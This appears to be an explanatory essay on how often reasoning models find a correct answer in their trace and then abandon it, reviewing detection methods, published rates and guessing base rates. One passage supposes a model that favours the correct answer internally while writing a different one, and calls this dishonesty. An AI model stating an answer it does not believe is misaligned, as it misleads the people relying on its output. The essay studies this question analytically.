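# Correct answers that reasoning models find and then abandon: latent knowledge or chance hits?

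## What could it mean that a model found the right answer and dropped it?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. This writing is called its reasoning trace, and on a hard mathematics problem it can run to thousands of words. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models famous in 2024, but OpenAI kept the traces private. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose traces anyone could read, and researchers have studied R1 and other open models closely since.

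Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct final answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) found a consistent pattern in R1's traces. The model restates the problem, breaks it down and reaches a first answer. It then reconsiders that answer, often several times and often with a word like "wait" or "alternatively", before it settles on a final one. They call the traces "thoughts", but note that they do not assume any likeness to human thoughts.

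When a model reconsiders an answer, it can correct a mistake or abandon a correct answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) studies models that reach a correct answer and then lose it by continuing to reason. In the puzzle experiments of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), models often found the correct solution to an easy puzzle early and then went on to explore wrong ones. In *ARBOR* (2026), a study of where long traces go wrong, between a sixth and a third of failing traces contained a complete correct solution. Such a model may have known the answer, or it may have tried several answers, one of which happened to be right.

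A benchmark is a set of test problems with recorded answers, called gold answers, which the researcher has and the model does not. A candidate answer is any answer that appears in a trace. A stated answer is a candidate that the model itself writes as its current conclusion. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) make this distinction by counting "Therefore, I think the answer is X", because the model could plausibly stop there, but not "Maybe the answer is X".

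A researcher can also extract a candidate answer before the model finishes. Every 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), Zhou and colleagues copied the trace, ended the thinking in the copy and asked for an answer, while the original continued undisturbed. This forced answer may differ from the model's final answer. Zhou and colleagues point out that two traces can each have a 50% chance of ending correct, even though an answer forced now would be right 75% of the time in one and 25% in the other.

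A candidate that matches the gold answer, in a trace whose final answer is wrong, is an abandoned correct answer.

### An invented example

In a made-up example, a model is asked how many four-digit codes can be formed from the digits 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 if no digit repeats and a code may begin with zero. There are five choices for the first digit, then four, three and two, so the answer is 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120. Current models would get this right, but a small problem keeps the arithmetic easy to follow. In this example, though, the model first answers 96 in its reasoning trace, goes back and answers 120, then goes back again and ends with 144.

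Perhaps the model knew the answer was 120. It would give 120 nearly every time, and even at the end it still had the information it needed to do so, but something moved it to 144. This would be latent knowledge, which is information that the model has and can use but leaves out of its final answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem behind the term with a model that predicts what security cameras will show. If someone tampers with the cameras, the predicted picture looks fine, yet the model may "know" (the quotation marks are in the original) about the tampering.

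Alternatively, the model may have reached 120 by valid reasoning and then lost it. Suppose it first counted 96 codes by excluding those that begin with zero, then saw that the problem allows them and added the missing 24 to get 120. Some lines later, it added the same 24 again. By the end, its reasoning no longer supported 120, and 144 was its most likely answer.

The model may instead have been searching. It worked out that once the first digit is fixed, there are 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to choose the other three. But it had no firm basis for deciding how many first digits to allow, so it tried four, then five, then six, which gave 96, 120 and 144. In that case 120 was a chance hit, a correct candidate that the model had no better reason to favour than the wrong ones. If it had stopped at 120, it would have scored a point without understanding the problem any better.

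The numbers 96, 120, 144 fit all of this equally well. A trace with three different answers is also unusual. Cheng and colleagues sampled three open models on five benchmarks, and in 84–89% of traces the model proposed only one distinct answer, repeating it five to nine times on average. Only about 3–4% of traces had three or more distinct answers. Those figures include traces that ended correctly, and the ones that ended wrong presumably contain more distinct answers. Still, a model that states only two different answers in a trace has had few chances to hit the right one by luck, unless one also counts the hedged guesses that Cheng and colleagues leave out.

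### What it would take to know

Philosophers usually deny that a true belief reached by luck is knowledge. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, a dealer asks a card player, Dylan, to name the top card of a freshly shuffled deck. Dylan, who is fond of jacks, says the jack of hearts and is right. The odds were 1 in 32, and hardly anyone would say Dylan knew. Plato made the same point with the example of a jury that a clever speaker talks into a true verdict.

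The definition of luck is less settled. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard proposes that a true belief is lucky if it would be false in most of the close alternatives where the person forms it the same way. We can only imagine those alternatives for Dylan, but a researcher can produce some of them for a language model by starting it afresh on the same problem, which is called a rerun.

The traditional account of knowledge requires justification as well as true belief. This rules out cases like William's in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001). He confidently believes, on no particular basis, that a coin will land tails, and turns out to be right. But in 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who had good reasons for beliefs that were true only by accident. Similarly, a model that misreads "four-digit" as "five-digit" in the codes problem will get the right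 answer, 120, by correctly computing 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 for the wrong question.

The opposite case is Albert, whom the philosopher Colin Radford invented in 1966. In a quiz on English history, Albert gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died and thinks he is guessing. But he also gets most of the other questions right, including many where he thought he was guessing. Radford concluded that Albert had learned these dates and never forgotten them, so he knows them even if he doesn't think he does. Some philosophers dispute this. Similarly, a reasoning model's hesitant "Hmm, maybe 120" does not prove that it hit the answer by chance. The evidence that Albert knows the dates is his record over many questions, and a single answer could not provide that evidence.

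*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) works out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would require of a language model. A lucky guess fails one definition because it is not a belief, and another because nothing justifies it. Under the paper's definition of belief, a model believes an answer if it gives that answer high confidence relative to the alternatives, so a model that would have written 96 or 144 with as much confidence as 120 does not believe 120. The paper also reports a survey of 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists, on whether language models currently know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes, while the computer scientists split almost evenly.

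We don't need to settle that dispute. Here, a model "knows" that the answer is 120 if it produces 120 reliably, favours it over alternatives such as 96 and 144, and can recognise it as right or support it with working. Someone who doubts that models know anything can read the word as shorthand for those abilities.

All of them come in degrees. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, make the degree exact for the matter of favouring. They pair each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one, take some score from the model for every answer, and define knowledge as

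K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs).

If the rivals in the codes problem are 96 and 144, there are two pairs, 120 with 96 and 120 with 144. A model that scores 120 above 96 but below 144 gets K = 1/2, and one that scores it above both gets K = 1. A K of 1/2 may not reflect any knowledge, because a model that scored answers at random would also average 1/2.

Gekhman and colleagues compare scores that use only a model's output probabilities, or its own verdict on an answer, with a score from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. On about 1,700 factual questions, the probe's score showed more knowledge than the others, by a relative average of 40% across three models. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. The models were recalling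 facts, such as who wrote a book, without a long reasoning trace, so the result does not transfer directly to reasoning models, but it does mean that latent knowledge can't be dismissed.

Reliability also has degrees, at least in principle. *HACK* (2025) sorts trivia questions by how many of six answers a model gets right. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 66.0% of the questions correctly all six times, 30.6% zero times, and only 3.4% one to five times. Knowledge of single facts therefore looks close to all or nothing. Partial reliability is more possible on a problem with several steps, because a model can know some of the steps and not others.

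*Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* describes a way to score partial knowledge, in which students cross out the options they believe are wrong. With five options, each wrong one crossed out earns a quarter of a point, and crossing out the right one loses a point. A student who can rule out only two options still has partial knowledge. The searching model is in the same position. It has ruled out 97 and 130, since neither is a multiple of 24, but favors neither 96 nor 120. Chance therefore explains only its final choice of 120 over 96.

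### The hindsight problem

Part of the difficulty is that whoever reads the trace already knows the gold answer. In the sequence 96, 120, 144, the number 120 stands out only because of that knowledge. If the problem had forbidden a leading zero, the gold answer would be 96, and the same three numbers would look as if the model had found the right answer first and then abandoned it.

People are bad at setting aside their knowledge of an outcome. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment in which participants estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's upcoming visit to the USSR. After they learned what had happened, their memories of their own estimates shifted towards it. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the likelihood of an outcome at 60.7%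 on average under hindsight instructions and 49.5% under foresight instructions. Those who started with hindsight instructions lowered their estimates by about ten points when the instructions changed, so asking the reader to judge as if the outcome were unknown helps reduce the bias.

Some labelling schemes do the reverse. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a study of models compressed to use fewer computing resources, used GPT-5 to sort errors into types. GPT-5 received the trace and the gold answer, with instructions to choose "overthinking" whenever the model finds the gold answer at any point and does not commit to it. Read literally, that rule puts the codes trace under overthinking even if the model was only running through multiples of 24. The label may be good enough for sorting errors, but it is weak evidence that the model had the answer, because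 it can apply just because the number appears in the trace.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tests models in a way that removes hindsight. Each task gives the model a table with one value missing, a tool that would look the value up, and an instruction not to guess. Each prompt has two possible hidden values, one that makes the model's answer right and one that makes it wrong, and the model cannot tell which it is facing. In one experiment, Qwen3-32B gave a firm answer without the look-up in 21 of 64 cases, and 11 of those answers were right and 10 were wrong. Someone who checked only the 11 right answers against the answer key might well credit the model with knowledge.

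The parallel is limited because Bronder's model lacked a fact it needed, whereas a mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. A reasoning model could therefore have had grounds for 120 that it did not have for 96. Finding out whether it did requires asking the same questions about 96 and 144 as about 120.

### Which observations would tell the explanations apart

The more distinct answers a trace tries, the more often one of them will match the gold answer by luck. The calculated rate of lucky matches depends on how we assume a model would guess.

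The researcher can then rerun the model, say fifty times. A model that knows the answer should end on 120 in most reruns, but so should one that had a sound method and slipped once. Reruns therefore cannot distinguish knowledge that the model kept from a reason that it lost. They can distinguish both from search, where the final answers should scatter over 96, 120, 144 and other multiples of 24. A slip that the model is prone to is harder to identify, because it will recur across reruns and look like ignorance.

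A continuation restarts the model from a fixed point in the old trace and keeps everything before that point. Suppose a researcher runs many continuations from just after the model has stated the correct answer, 120. If nearly all of them end at 144, something in the text so far is leading the model there. If only one in twenty does, the model abandoned 120 in the original trace mostly because of chance in the sampling.

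The working and the manner of the rejection matter too. A trace that sets out 5 × 4 × 3 × 2, with a reason for each factor, supports 120 in a way that "try five" does not. Adding 24 twice is a mistake a reader can identify. A bare "Wait" is much weaker evidence that the model had found a fault, or thought it had. Cheng and colleagues found that such words follow at least half of the answers proposed mid-trace, yet most traces never change their answer.

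If we can measure the model's confidence, it could help us tell these explanations apart. A model that had any grounds for the correct answer, 120, should have been more confident when it reached 120 than when it reached 96. By the end of the trace, a model that lost its reason for 120 would rate 144 higher, while a model that kept its knowledge would still rate 120 higher. Only the second model could be accused of dishonesty, because it favours 120 while writing 144.

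## How are abandoned correct answers detected, and how common are they?

Researchers look for abandoned correct answers in four main ways. They search the trace for the gold answer, extract the answers the model states, force the model to answer at checkpoints, or show another model the gold answer and ask it to judge the trace. These methods count different things, and each can produce false positives.

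### Searching the text for the gold answer

The simplest method is to search the text of traces that end in a wrong answer and count those in which the gold answer appears anywhere. This misses very few abandoned correct answers, as long as the search matches equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2.

A search for the gold answer can match a number that the model wrote for another reason. Suppose the codes problem asked for three-digit codes, so that the gold answer was 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. A model that mistakenly counts four-digit codes will work out 5 × 4 = 20, then 20 × 3 = 60, then 60 × 2 = 120, and answer 120. The search finds 60 in the trace, although the model wrote it only as a step toward 120 and never proposed it as an answer.

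Karki, Kamphuis and Frey (2025), in *EasyMath*, tried to estimate how often such accidents happen. EasyMath is a benchmark of everyday mathematics for small language models. Its scoring program extracts every mathematical expression from a response and marks the response correct if any of them matches the gold answer, so accidental matches inflate the scores. The estimate allows for two kinds of accident. The gold answer may be one of the numbers in the question, with probability P(Q), or one of the intermediate values on a typical path to the solution, with probability P(I). The probability that a wrong response mentions the gold answer by accident is then

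P(accident) = P(Q) + P(I) × (1 − P(Q)).

The factor 1 − P(Q) prevents double counting when the gold answer is in both places. For word problems, Karki and colleagues suggest a P(Q) of about 0.05. If P(I) were also 0.05, the formula would give 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0975, or 9.75%. Their average over the whole benchmark was 4.19%, which would lower one model's score from 74.92% to 73.87%.

We should not apply the 4.19% to reasoning models. Karki and colleagues calculated it from rough probabilities they assigned to each category of problem, not from a count of chance matches in real responses. Their questions can be as easy as "What is 5 plus 3?", while a long reasoning trace on a hard problem contains far more numbers. The formula also has no term for values that come from solving the wrong problem, like the 60 above. In a multiple-choice test, the question contains the gold answer, so P(Q)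 is 1 and the search finds a match in any trace that goes through the options.

A language model can search the traces instead. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, gave 28 reasoning models 422 very simple questions. For each wrong final answer, they asked DeepSeek-V3 whether the trace explicitly mentioned the correct answer. They chart the results for each model and say only that models "sometimes" mention the correct answer and then deviate from it. In one of their examples, the model reached the correct answer and then undermined it by checking too much. In another, it considered the correct answer and rejected it.

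Those examples are convincing, but the count also includes much weaker cases. One of the questions asks whether the word "hello" is English or Japanese, so a model mentions the correct answer as soon as it restates the question. The labels are also imperfect. Three authors reviewed 200 responses by hand and found that DeepSeek-V3 had sorted 90.5% of them correctly, with a kappa of 0.63. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is probably much lower than the raw accuracy because most responses belong to the same category, which makes high accuracy easy to reach by chance.

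### Extracting stated answers

A stricter method counts only stated answers. This removes most intermediate values, such as the 60 in "20 × 3 = 60".

In *MamaReason*, Adewuyi, Moyondafoluwa and colleagues (2026) gave a clinical language model 434 descriptions of maternal and child-health cases, with a limit of 3,000 tokens for each. The model failed to deliver a usable diagnosis in 94 cases, usually because it was still reasoning when it reached the limit. They then used a fixed set of rules to look for the last diagnosis the model had asserted in its reasoning, and found one in 75 of the 94.

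In 71 of those 75 cases, the extracted diagnosis came up at least twice in the last 500 tokens of the reasoning. Where the model finished normally, its diagnosis came up that often in 338 of 340 cases, so repeated mentions don't show that the model was stuck on a diagnosis or help identify which traces went wrong. Repeated assertions are more useful for this, since the model repeatedly asserted the same diagnosis in 35 of the 75 failures and in only 15 of the 340 normal cases.

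Adewuyi and colleagues also made the model finish the 94 incomplete responses. In 67 of the 75 cases with an extracted diagnosis, the model gave that same diagnosis. An earlier version of the model did so in 58 of 75. The answer given on demand therefore differed from the extracted one in 11% of cases for the newer version and 23% for the earlier one. These models had run out of space and had not abandoned an answer, but a search for abandoned answers would also produce different counts depending on whether it extracted stated answers or made the model finish.

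Extraction has its own false positives. A model may state the answer to part of the problem, or to a variant of it, as in "If a code can't begin with zero, the answer is 96." It may also lose a correct answer only because of how it words the final one. In one of the clinical cases, the model's reasoning contained the correct diagnosis, a haemorrhage after childbirth with a clotting disorder. The final answer left out the clotting disorder, and the evaluator marked it wrong. This case fits the definition of an abandoned correct answer, but the model may only have shortened its diagnosis.

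The method also misses cases where a model works out the right answer without stating it. The rules detected no stated answer in 19 of the 94 failures. Cheng and colleagues found that most traces contain only one distinct stated answer, so a count of stated answers will tend to be low.

### Forcing an answer at checkpoints

Forced answers avoid the problem of interpreting the text, since the researcher only has to compare each one with the gold answer.

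Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, forced answers from five open models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions on many subjects with ten options. They let each model reason to the end, then cut the trace at every tenth of its length. After each cut, they added text that closed the reasoning, had the model produce a single token for the option letter, and took the most probable letter as the forced answer.

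These forced answers depend on the reasoning. A model was right 18 to 33 percentage points more often with its full trace than with no trace. When Ballon and colleagues replaced the trace with an equally long one from a different question, accuracy changed by between −18 and +3 points.

They call a question "lost" if the model answers it correctly with no reasoning and wrongly with the full trace. The models lost 7–11% of the questions on GPQA Diamond and 4–5% on MMLU-Pro. This comparison misses cases where a model starts out wrong, finds the correct answer partway through the trace and then drops it. Many of the lost answers were probably guesses, since the models answered only 31–42% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly without reasoning, and picking options at random would give 25%.

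Formatting can also make a model appear to abandon a correct answer when its reasoning hasn't changed. Qwen3-8B, one of the five models, did noticeably worse with its full trace than with the first nine tenths of it. In 27% of its traces, it had written a formatting command for boxing the answer, which made the letter A more likely as the next token. If the correct answer was B, the model could therefore appear to abandon it at the last moment.

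A more basic reservation about all forced answers is that the model never asserted them. The researcher produced them in a copy of the trace, and the original may contain no sign of them. If a model would have answered 120 when interrupted halfway but never wrote 120 in the trace it completed, it is a stretch to say that it found 120, and "abandoned" may be the wrong word.

A correct forced answer can also rest on a tiny preference. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examines image questions that a model went on to answer wrongly. Before any reasoning, the model was close to undecided: the correct option scored 0.285, and the wrong option it eventually chose scored 0.268. By a quarter of the way through the reasoning, the wrong option was ahead. Recording only the top option would hide how close the scores were and make it look as if the model first had the right answer and then reasoned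 its way out of it.

Forced answers are also unstable. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of the trace. On multiple-choice questions, the answer of the small model Qwen3-4B never changed in 59% of traces. On mathematics problems with mostly numeric answers, it changed 7.15 times per trace on average. About 3.4 times per trace, the model switched to another answer and returned to the old one within a few sentences. When Datta and colleagues counted a new answer only if it held for several sentences in a row, the average fell from 7.15 changes to 1.64. For GPT-OSS-20B, set to reason at length, it fell from 13.02 to 2.35.

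Brief changes matter because one correct forced answer is usually enough for a trace to count as containing an abandoned correct answer. Suppose the gold answer is 120 and the forced answers are 96, 96, 120, 96, 96. A researcher looking for any match will report that the model found 120 and dropped it, but after smoothing, the answer is 96 throughout. Datta and colleagues counted all changes without separating those from right to wrong, so their figures don't measure how many correct answers the models abandoned. The figures do suggest that an unsmoothed count would include many correct answers that lasted only a sentence or two.

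Forcing several answers at each checkpoint helps because it gives a share of correct answers instead of a single hit or miss. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) describes an experiment that forced 16 answers at each checkpoint. The spacing of checkpoints can also affect how many abandoned correct answers are found. In one set of 240 traces, Zhou and colleagues found five with checkpoints every 1,024 or every 512 tokens, and seven with checkpoints every 256.

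### Asking a judge that has seen the gold answer

A judge model can recognise an answer in unusual wording and tell a conclusion from an intermediate value, but its verdict depends on what the researcher asks it to look for. In *TuringSpace* (2026), a study of models solving interactive CAPTCHAs, Claude Opus 5.5 labelled each attempt. A correct solution counted only if the solving model had supported it with an observation or computation, which excluded bare guesses, but "most of the solution" was enough. By this standard, models that reasoned out the correct solution usually did not adopt it.

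Showing the judge the gold answer brings back the hindsight problem. For *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, the researchers adjusted GPT-5's instructions until its labels agreed with human ones over 95% of the time. That agreement is good evidence that GPT-5 applied the categories as people would, but not that the reasoning model had grounds for the gold answer in the traces labelled "overthinking".

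Measures based on the gold answer can also be circular. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests how models choose the best explanation for a set of observations, found that the gold hypothesis featured more in traces that ended correctly, and that this difference grew towards the end of the trace. It describes this pattern as "partly by construction". A trace that ends on the gold hypothesis has to mention it, so its absence from a failing trace does little to explain why the model failed.

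The highest published rate comes from an early study of this type, *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025). They examined QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, two open models now far behind the best ones, to find out why wrong responses switch so often between approaches. The model might find a good approach and give up on it too soon, which they call underthinking, or it might never understand the problem and try one useless approach after another.

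To find out, they used Llama-3.3-70B to split each trace into "thoughts", starting a new one wherever the model changed its approach. They then gave two judge models, both trained on R1's output, the problem, a single thought and the gold answer, and asked them to judge whether the thought could lead to that answer and to give a confidence score out of 2. A thought counted as correct if either judge gave it a 2. Across competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond, over 70% of the incorrect responses contained at least one correct thought.

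A thought can count as correct here without reaching an answer. In the first of the 25 thoughts in the paper's main example, the model notes that two equations resemble those of ellipses and sets out to find their common points. Wang and colleagues treat this thought as correct, though the model is still a long way from an answer. A judge that is good at mathematics and has the final answer may fill in the missing steps itself. The 70% therefore measures promising starts, and it could be high even if the models almost never reached the gold answer and then dropped it.

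The judges also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested them on the final thoughts of 90 responses to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The correct labels were clear because each final thought either led to the gold answer or did not. The judges were right about 82.9% of the 35 correct thoughts and 81.8% of the 55 incorrect ones, which means they labeled 10 incorrect thoughts as correct.

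An error rate of 18% sounds tolerable for a single thought. But a response counts if any of its thoughts passes, so the errors add up. The paper does not make the following calculation, but its figures allow it. Suppose every thought in a response is wrong, the judges pass each one with probability 0.182, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least one of n thoughts passes is then

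1 − 0.818ⁿ.

Under these assumptions, even if none of the thoughts were correct, the judges would report at least one correct thought in about 70% of six-thought responses (1 − 0.818⁶). For the 25 thoughts in the example, the probability is about 99%.

These assumptions are uncertain. With only 55 test items, the true error rate could be from about 10% to 30%, which would put the result for six thoughts between 48% and 89%. The errors are probably not independent, because the same judges see the same problem each time and may repeat a mistake. If they always misjudged either every thought in a response or none, the result would be 18% regardless of the number of thoughts. The error rate may also differ for thoughts in the middle of a trace. A wrong final thought usually ends in a wrong answer that the judges can compare with the gold one, whereas an unfinished thought gives them less evidence.

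The calculation shows that errors by the judges could produce a figure of this size. It doesn't show that the thoughts judged correct were actually wrong, and some clearly were good starts. Judge errors could also explain a second finding, that in more than half of these responses over 10% of the thoughts were judged correct. If the judges pass 18% of wrong thoughts, we would expect a similar result even if none of the thoughts were correct.

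The errors also affect the paper's underthinking score. For a wrong response, the score is the share of tokens that come after the first correct thought. In the ellipse example, the first thought ends after 411 of 7,681 tokens, so the score is 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946. If the judges mark an incorrect thought near the start of a long trace as correct, that response also gets a score close to 1.

### Why the published rates differ so much

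The table lists published rates from lowest to highest.

| Study | Model and task | What counts as having the correct answer | Percentage of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen3.5-2B, MATH-500 | Correct forced answer in the first 2,048 tokens | All traces | 1.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | Same | All traces | 3.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OlympiadBench | Same | All traces | 3.8% |
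| Ballon and colleagues | Five models, MMLU-Pro | Correct forced answer before any reasoning | All questions | 4–5% |
| Ballon and colleagues | Five models, GPQA Diamond | Same | All questions | 7–11% |
| *Quantized Reasoning Models* | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | GPT-5 finds the correct solution in the trace | Wrong answers | 26% |
| *Quantized Reasoning Models* | Same model, compressed to 3 bits | Same | Wrong answers | 52% |
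| Wang and colleagues | QwQ-32B-Preview and R1, mathematics and science | Judges say a thought could lead to the gold answer | Wrong answers | Over 70% |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of denominator. The 26% in the table is 19 of the 72 wrong answers that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Those 19 cases are 3.8% of all 500 responses, close to the 3.4% of all traces that Zhou and colleagues found for the same model on the harder problems from the same benchmark. The close match is partly luck, since one study used a judge and the other used forced answers with a tighter limit on length.

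The choice of denominator matters even more for a strong model, because it gives so few wrong responses. R1 solved 92.5% of the hardest MATH-500 problems. If 70% of its wrong responses there contained a correct thought, those would make up only about 5% of all its responses. Dividing by wrong responses is useful for describing a typical failure, while dividing by all responses is useful for estimating how much accuracy a model could gain by stopping at the right moment.

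The rate also depends on what counts as having the correct answer. Over 70% of wrong answers come with a thought that could lead to the gold answer, while 26% of wrong answers from the uncompressed R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B come with a correct solution somewhere in the trace. A promising start is much easier to find than a finished solution, but the models and tasks also differ, so the standard may not account for the whole gap.

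Some of the variation in how often models abandon correct answers is real. Compressing R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to 3 bits raised the number of abandoned correct answers from 19 to 139 out of 500, with the same problems and the same judge. But the compressed model's traces were also 4.5 times as long, averaging 23,400 tokens instead of 5,200, which gave it many more opportunities to write the gold answer by chance.

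## How many correct answers would guessing alone produce?

The base rate is how often a correct candidate would appear if the model were only guessing, and it depends on what guessing means. With five candidates besides the final answer, two reasonable definitions give 0.5% and 41%.

### At least one success in k attempts

The usual starting point is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. The attempts are independent, so all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and therefore

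pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is above zero, pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each, it wrote at least one program that passed the tests for 70.2% of the problems.

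A researcher doesn't know p and has to estimate it by running the model n times and counting the c correct attempts. It is tempting to put c/n into the formula in place of p, but Chen and colleagues showed that this gives a biased estimate. They used

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and gets 2 right, and we want pass@3. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts from ten, and 56 of them use only the eight failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. Putting 2/10 into the simple formula gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49. The simple formula comes out too low on average because it works as if the same attempt could be drawn twice, which leaves fewer different attempts in the group.

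Chen and colleagues also describe pass@k as the score of the best of k attempts, picked by an oracle that already knows the tests. With 100 attempts per problem, a further-trained version of Codex scored 77.5% when the oracle picked the program and 44.5% when the researchers picked the program to which the model gave the highest average log-probability. A researcher who searches a failing trace for the gold answer is like the oracle, because they already know which answer is correct.

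### From separate attempts to one trace

Two things change when we apply this to a single trace. We count distinct candidates, since writing 96 five times gives only one chance of being right. We also already know that the final answer is wrong.

Suppose a problem has m possible answers. The final answer is wrong, so the gold answer is one of the other m − 1. If the trace contains j other candidates and the model drew them uniformly at random, the gold answer is among them with probability

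j / (m − 1).

If a model guesses at random and its final answer to a four-option question is wrong, the correct answer is one of the other three options. A trace that also tried one of those three has a 1/3 chance of containing the correct answer. The chance rises to 2/3 if it tried two, and a trace that tried all three is certain to contain it. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so five different guesses besides the wrong final answer would include the correct one with probability 5/999, or about 0.5%.

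*INFUSER* (2026), a study of how models can train themselves to reason, left purely multiple-choice benchmarks out of its pass@k tests because a model could raise its score on them just by guessing many times. Numerical answers can have the same problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a model on a set of probability problems with only 30 distinct answers among them. Given 8,192 attempts at each problem, the model solved every problem at least once.

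Counting answers that the model has already ruled out can also make a chance hit look too unlikely. The searching model in the codes problem had narrowed the answer to multiples of 24. If it had also ruled out numbers of 200 or more, eight possibilities were left. It tried 96 and 120 before ending on 144. Two random guesses among the seven possibilities other than 144 would include the gold answer 2/7 of the time, or 29%. If we had assumed that every number from 0 to 999 was equally likely, we would have put that chance at 0.2% and concluded that the model almost certainly had some information about 120 in particular.

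### Two base rates that answer different questions

Comparing a model's answers with uniform guessing tests whether the model has any information about the answer. This baseline is easy for a reasoning model to beat on an open-ended problem, since almost any relevant reasoning step narrows the possibilities.

The other base rate is the model's own success rate in single attempts at the same problem, which we can use to check whether a hit shows more than the model's ordinary ability. If a model solves a problem once in ten attempts, then five attempts have a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of including at least one success. A correct answer among five candidates is then unremarkable, although it would be very unlikely under uniform guessing.

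Bayes' rule shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that before reading the trace we give a 20% probability to the model's knowing the answer, and that a model that knows it would write it somewhere in a failing trace 90% of the time. Both numbers are invented. If b is the base rate, the probability that the model knew, given a hit, is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × b).

| Assumed way of guessing | Base rate b | Probability that the model knew |
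|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 1,000 possible answers, five other candidates | 0.5% | 98% |
| Uniform, four options, one other candidate | 33% | 40% |
| Own success rate of 10%, five other candidates | 41% | 35% |

The same trace can therefore make it nearly certain that the model knew the answer, or leave that less likely than not. A correct answer to an AIME problem is excellent evidence against blind guessing, but it is weak evidence that the model knew the answer if we already know that it solves the problem one time in ten.

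A hit can reflect knowledge rather than luck even when the base rate of the second kind is high. A model that solves a problem in 90% of its attempts would almost always produce a hit in five tries, and we would say that it knows the answer. We learn from the comparison only that the hit adds no information beyond the success rate.

The success rate also has to be specific to the problem in question. A benchmark average mixes problems the model always solves with problems it never solves, and the failing traces come mostly from the hard ones, so using the average would make the base rate too high.

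### Attempts within a trace are not independent

The 41% assumes independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on coding agents that shares its main title with the one by Dragoi and colleagues, warns against using the pass@k formula without that independence. It describes a "category error" in which n stands for the number of test cases run on a single program instead of the number of programs sampled. Counting the candidates in one trace raises a similar problem, because the model writes each candidate with all the earlier ones in its context.

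One early mistake can make every later candidate wrong. If a model overlooks the rule against repeated digits in the codes problem, it starts from 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. Correcting for leading zeros or anything else won't bring it to 120 until it rereads the question. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when the first step of a trace points to a wrong answer, the final answer is likely to be wrong too.

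When failures cluster like this, five candidates from one trace are less likely to include a correct answer than five independent attempts. If half of all traces begin with a misreading that makes every candidate wrong, and each candidate in the other half is correct with probability 0.2, the average is still 0.1 per candidate, but the chance of at least one hit in five falls from 41% to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) = 34%. If all the candidates in a trace succeeded or failed together, it would be 10%. Looking only at traces that ended wrong lowers the base rate further, because more of those traces began badly.

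Dependence can also raise the chance of a hit. A model that has just rejected 96 will usually try something else, whereas a fresh attempt might return to 96. If five different candidates each have a 10% chance of being the gold answer, the chance that one of them is correct is 50%. That is the maximum under any kind of dependence, so for p = 0.1 and five candidates the true base rate lies between 10% and 50%.

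### The best of 372 forced answers

These base rates matter most for studies that force many answers from each trace. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) forced an answer before the first step of each trace and after every step, treating each line break as the end of a step. To force each answer, they added a line beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem". A second model then extracted the answer for comparison with the gold answer.

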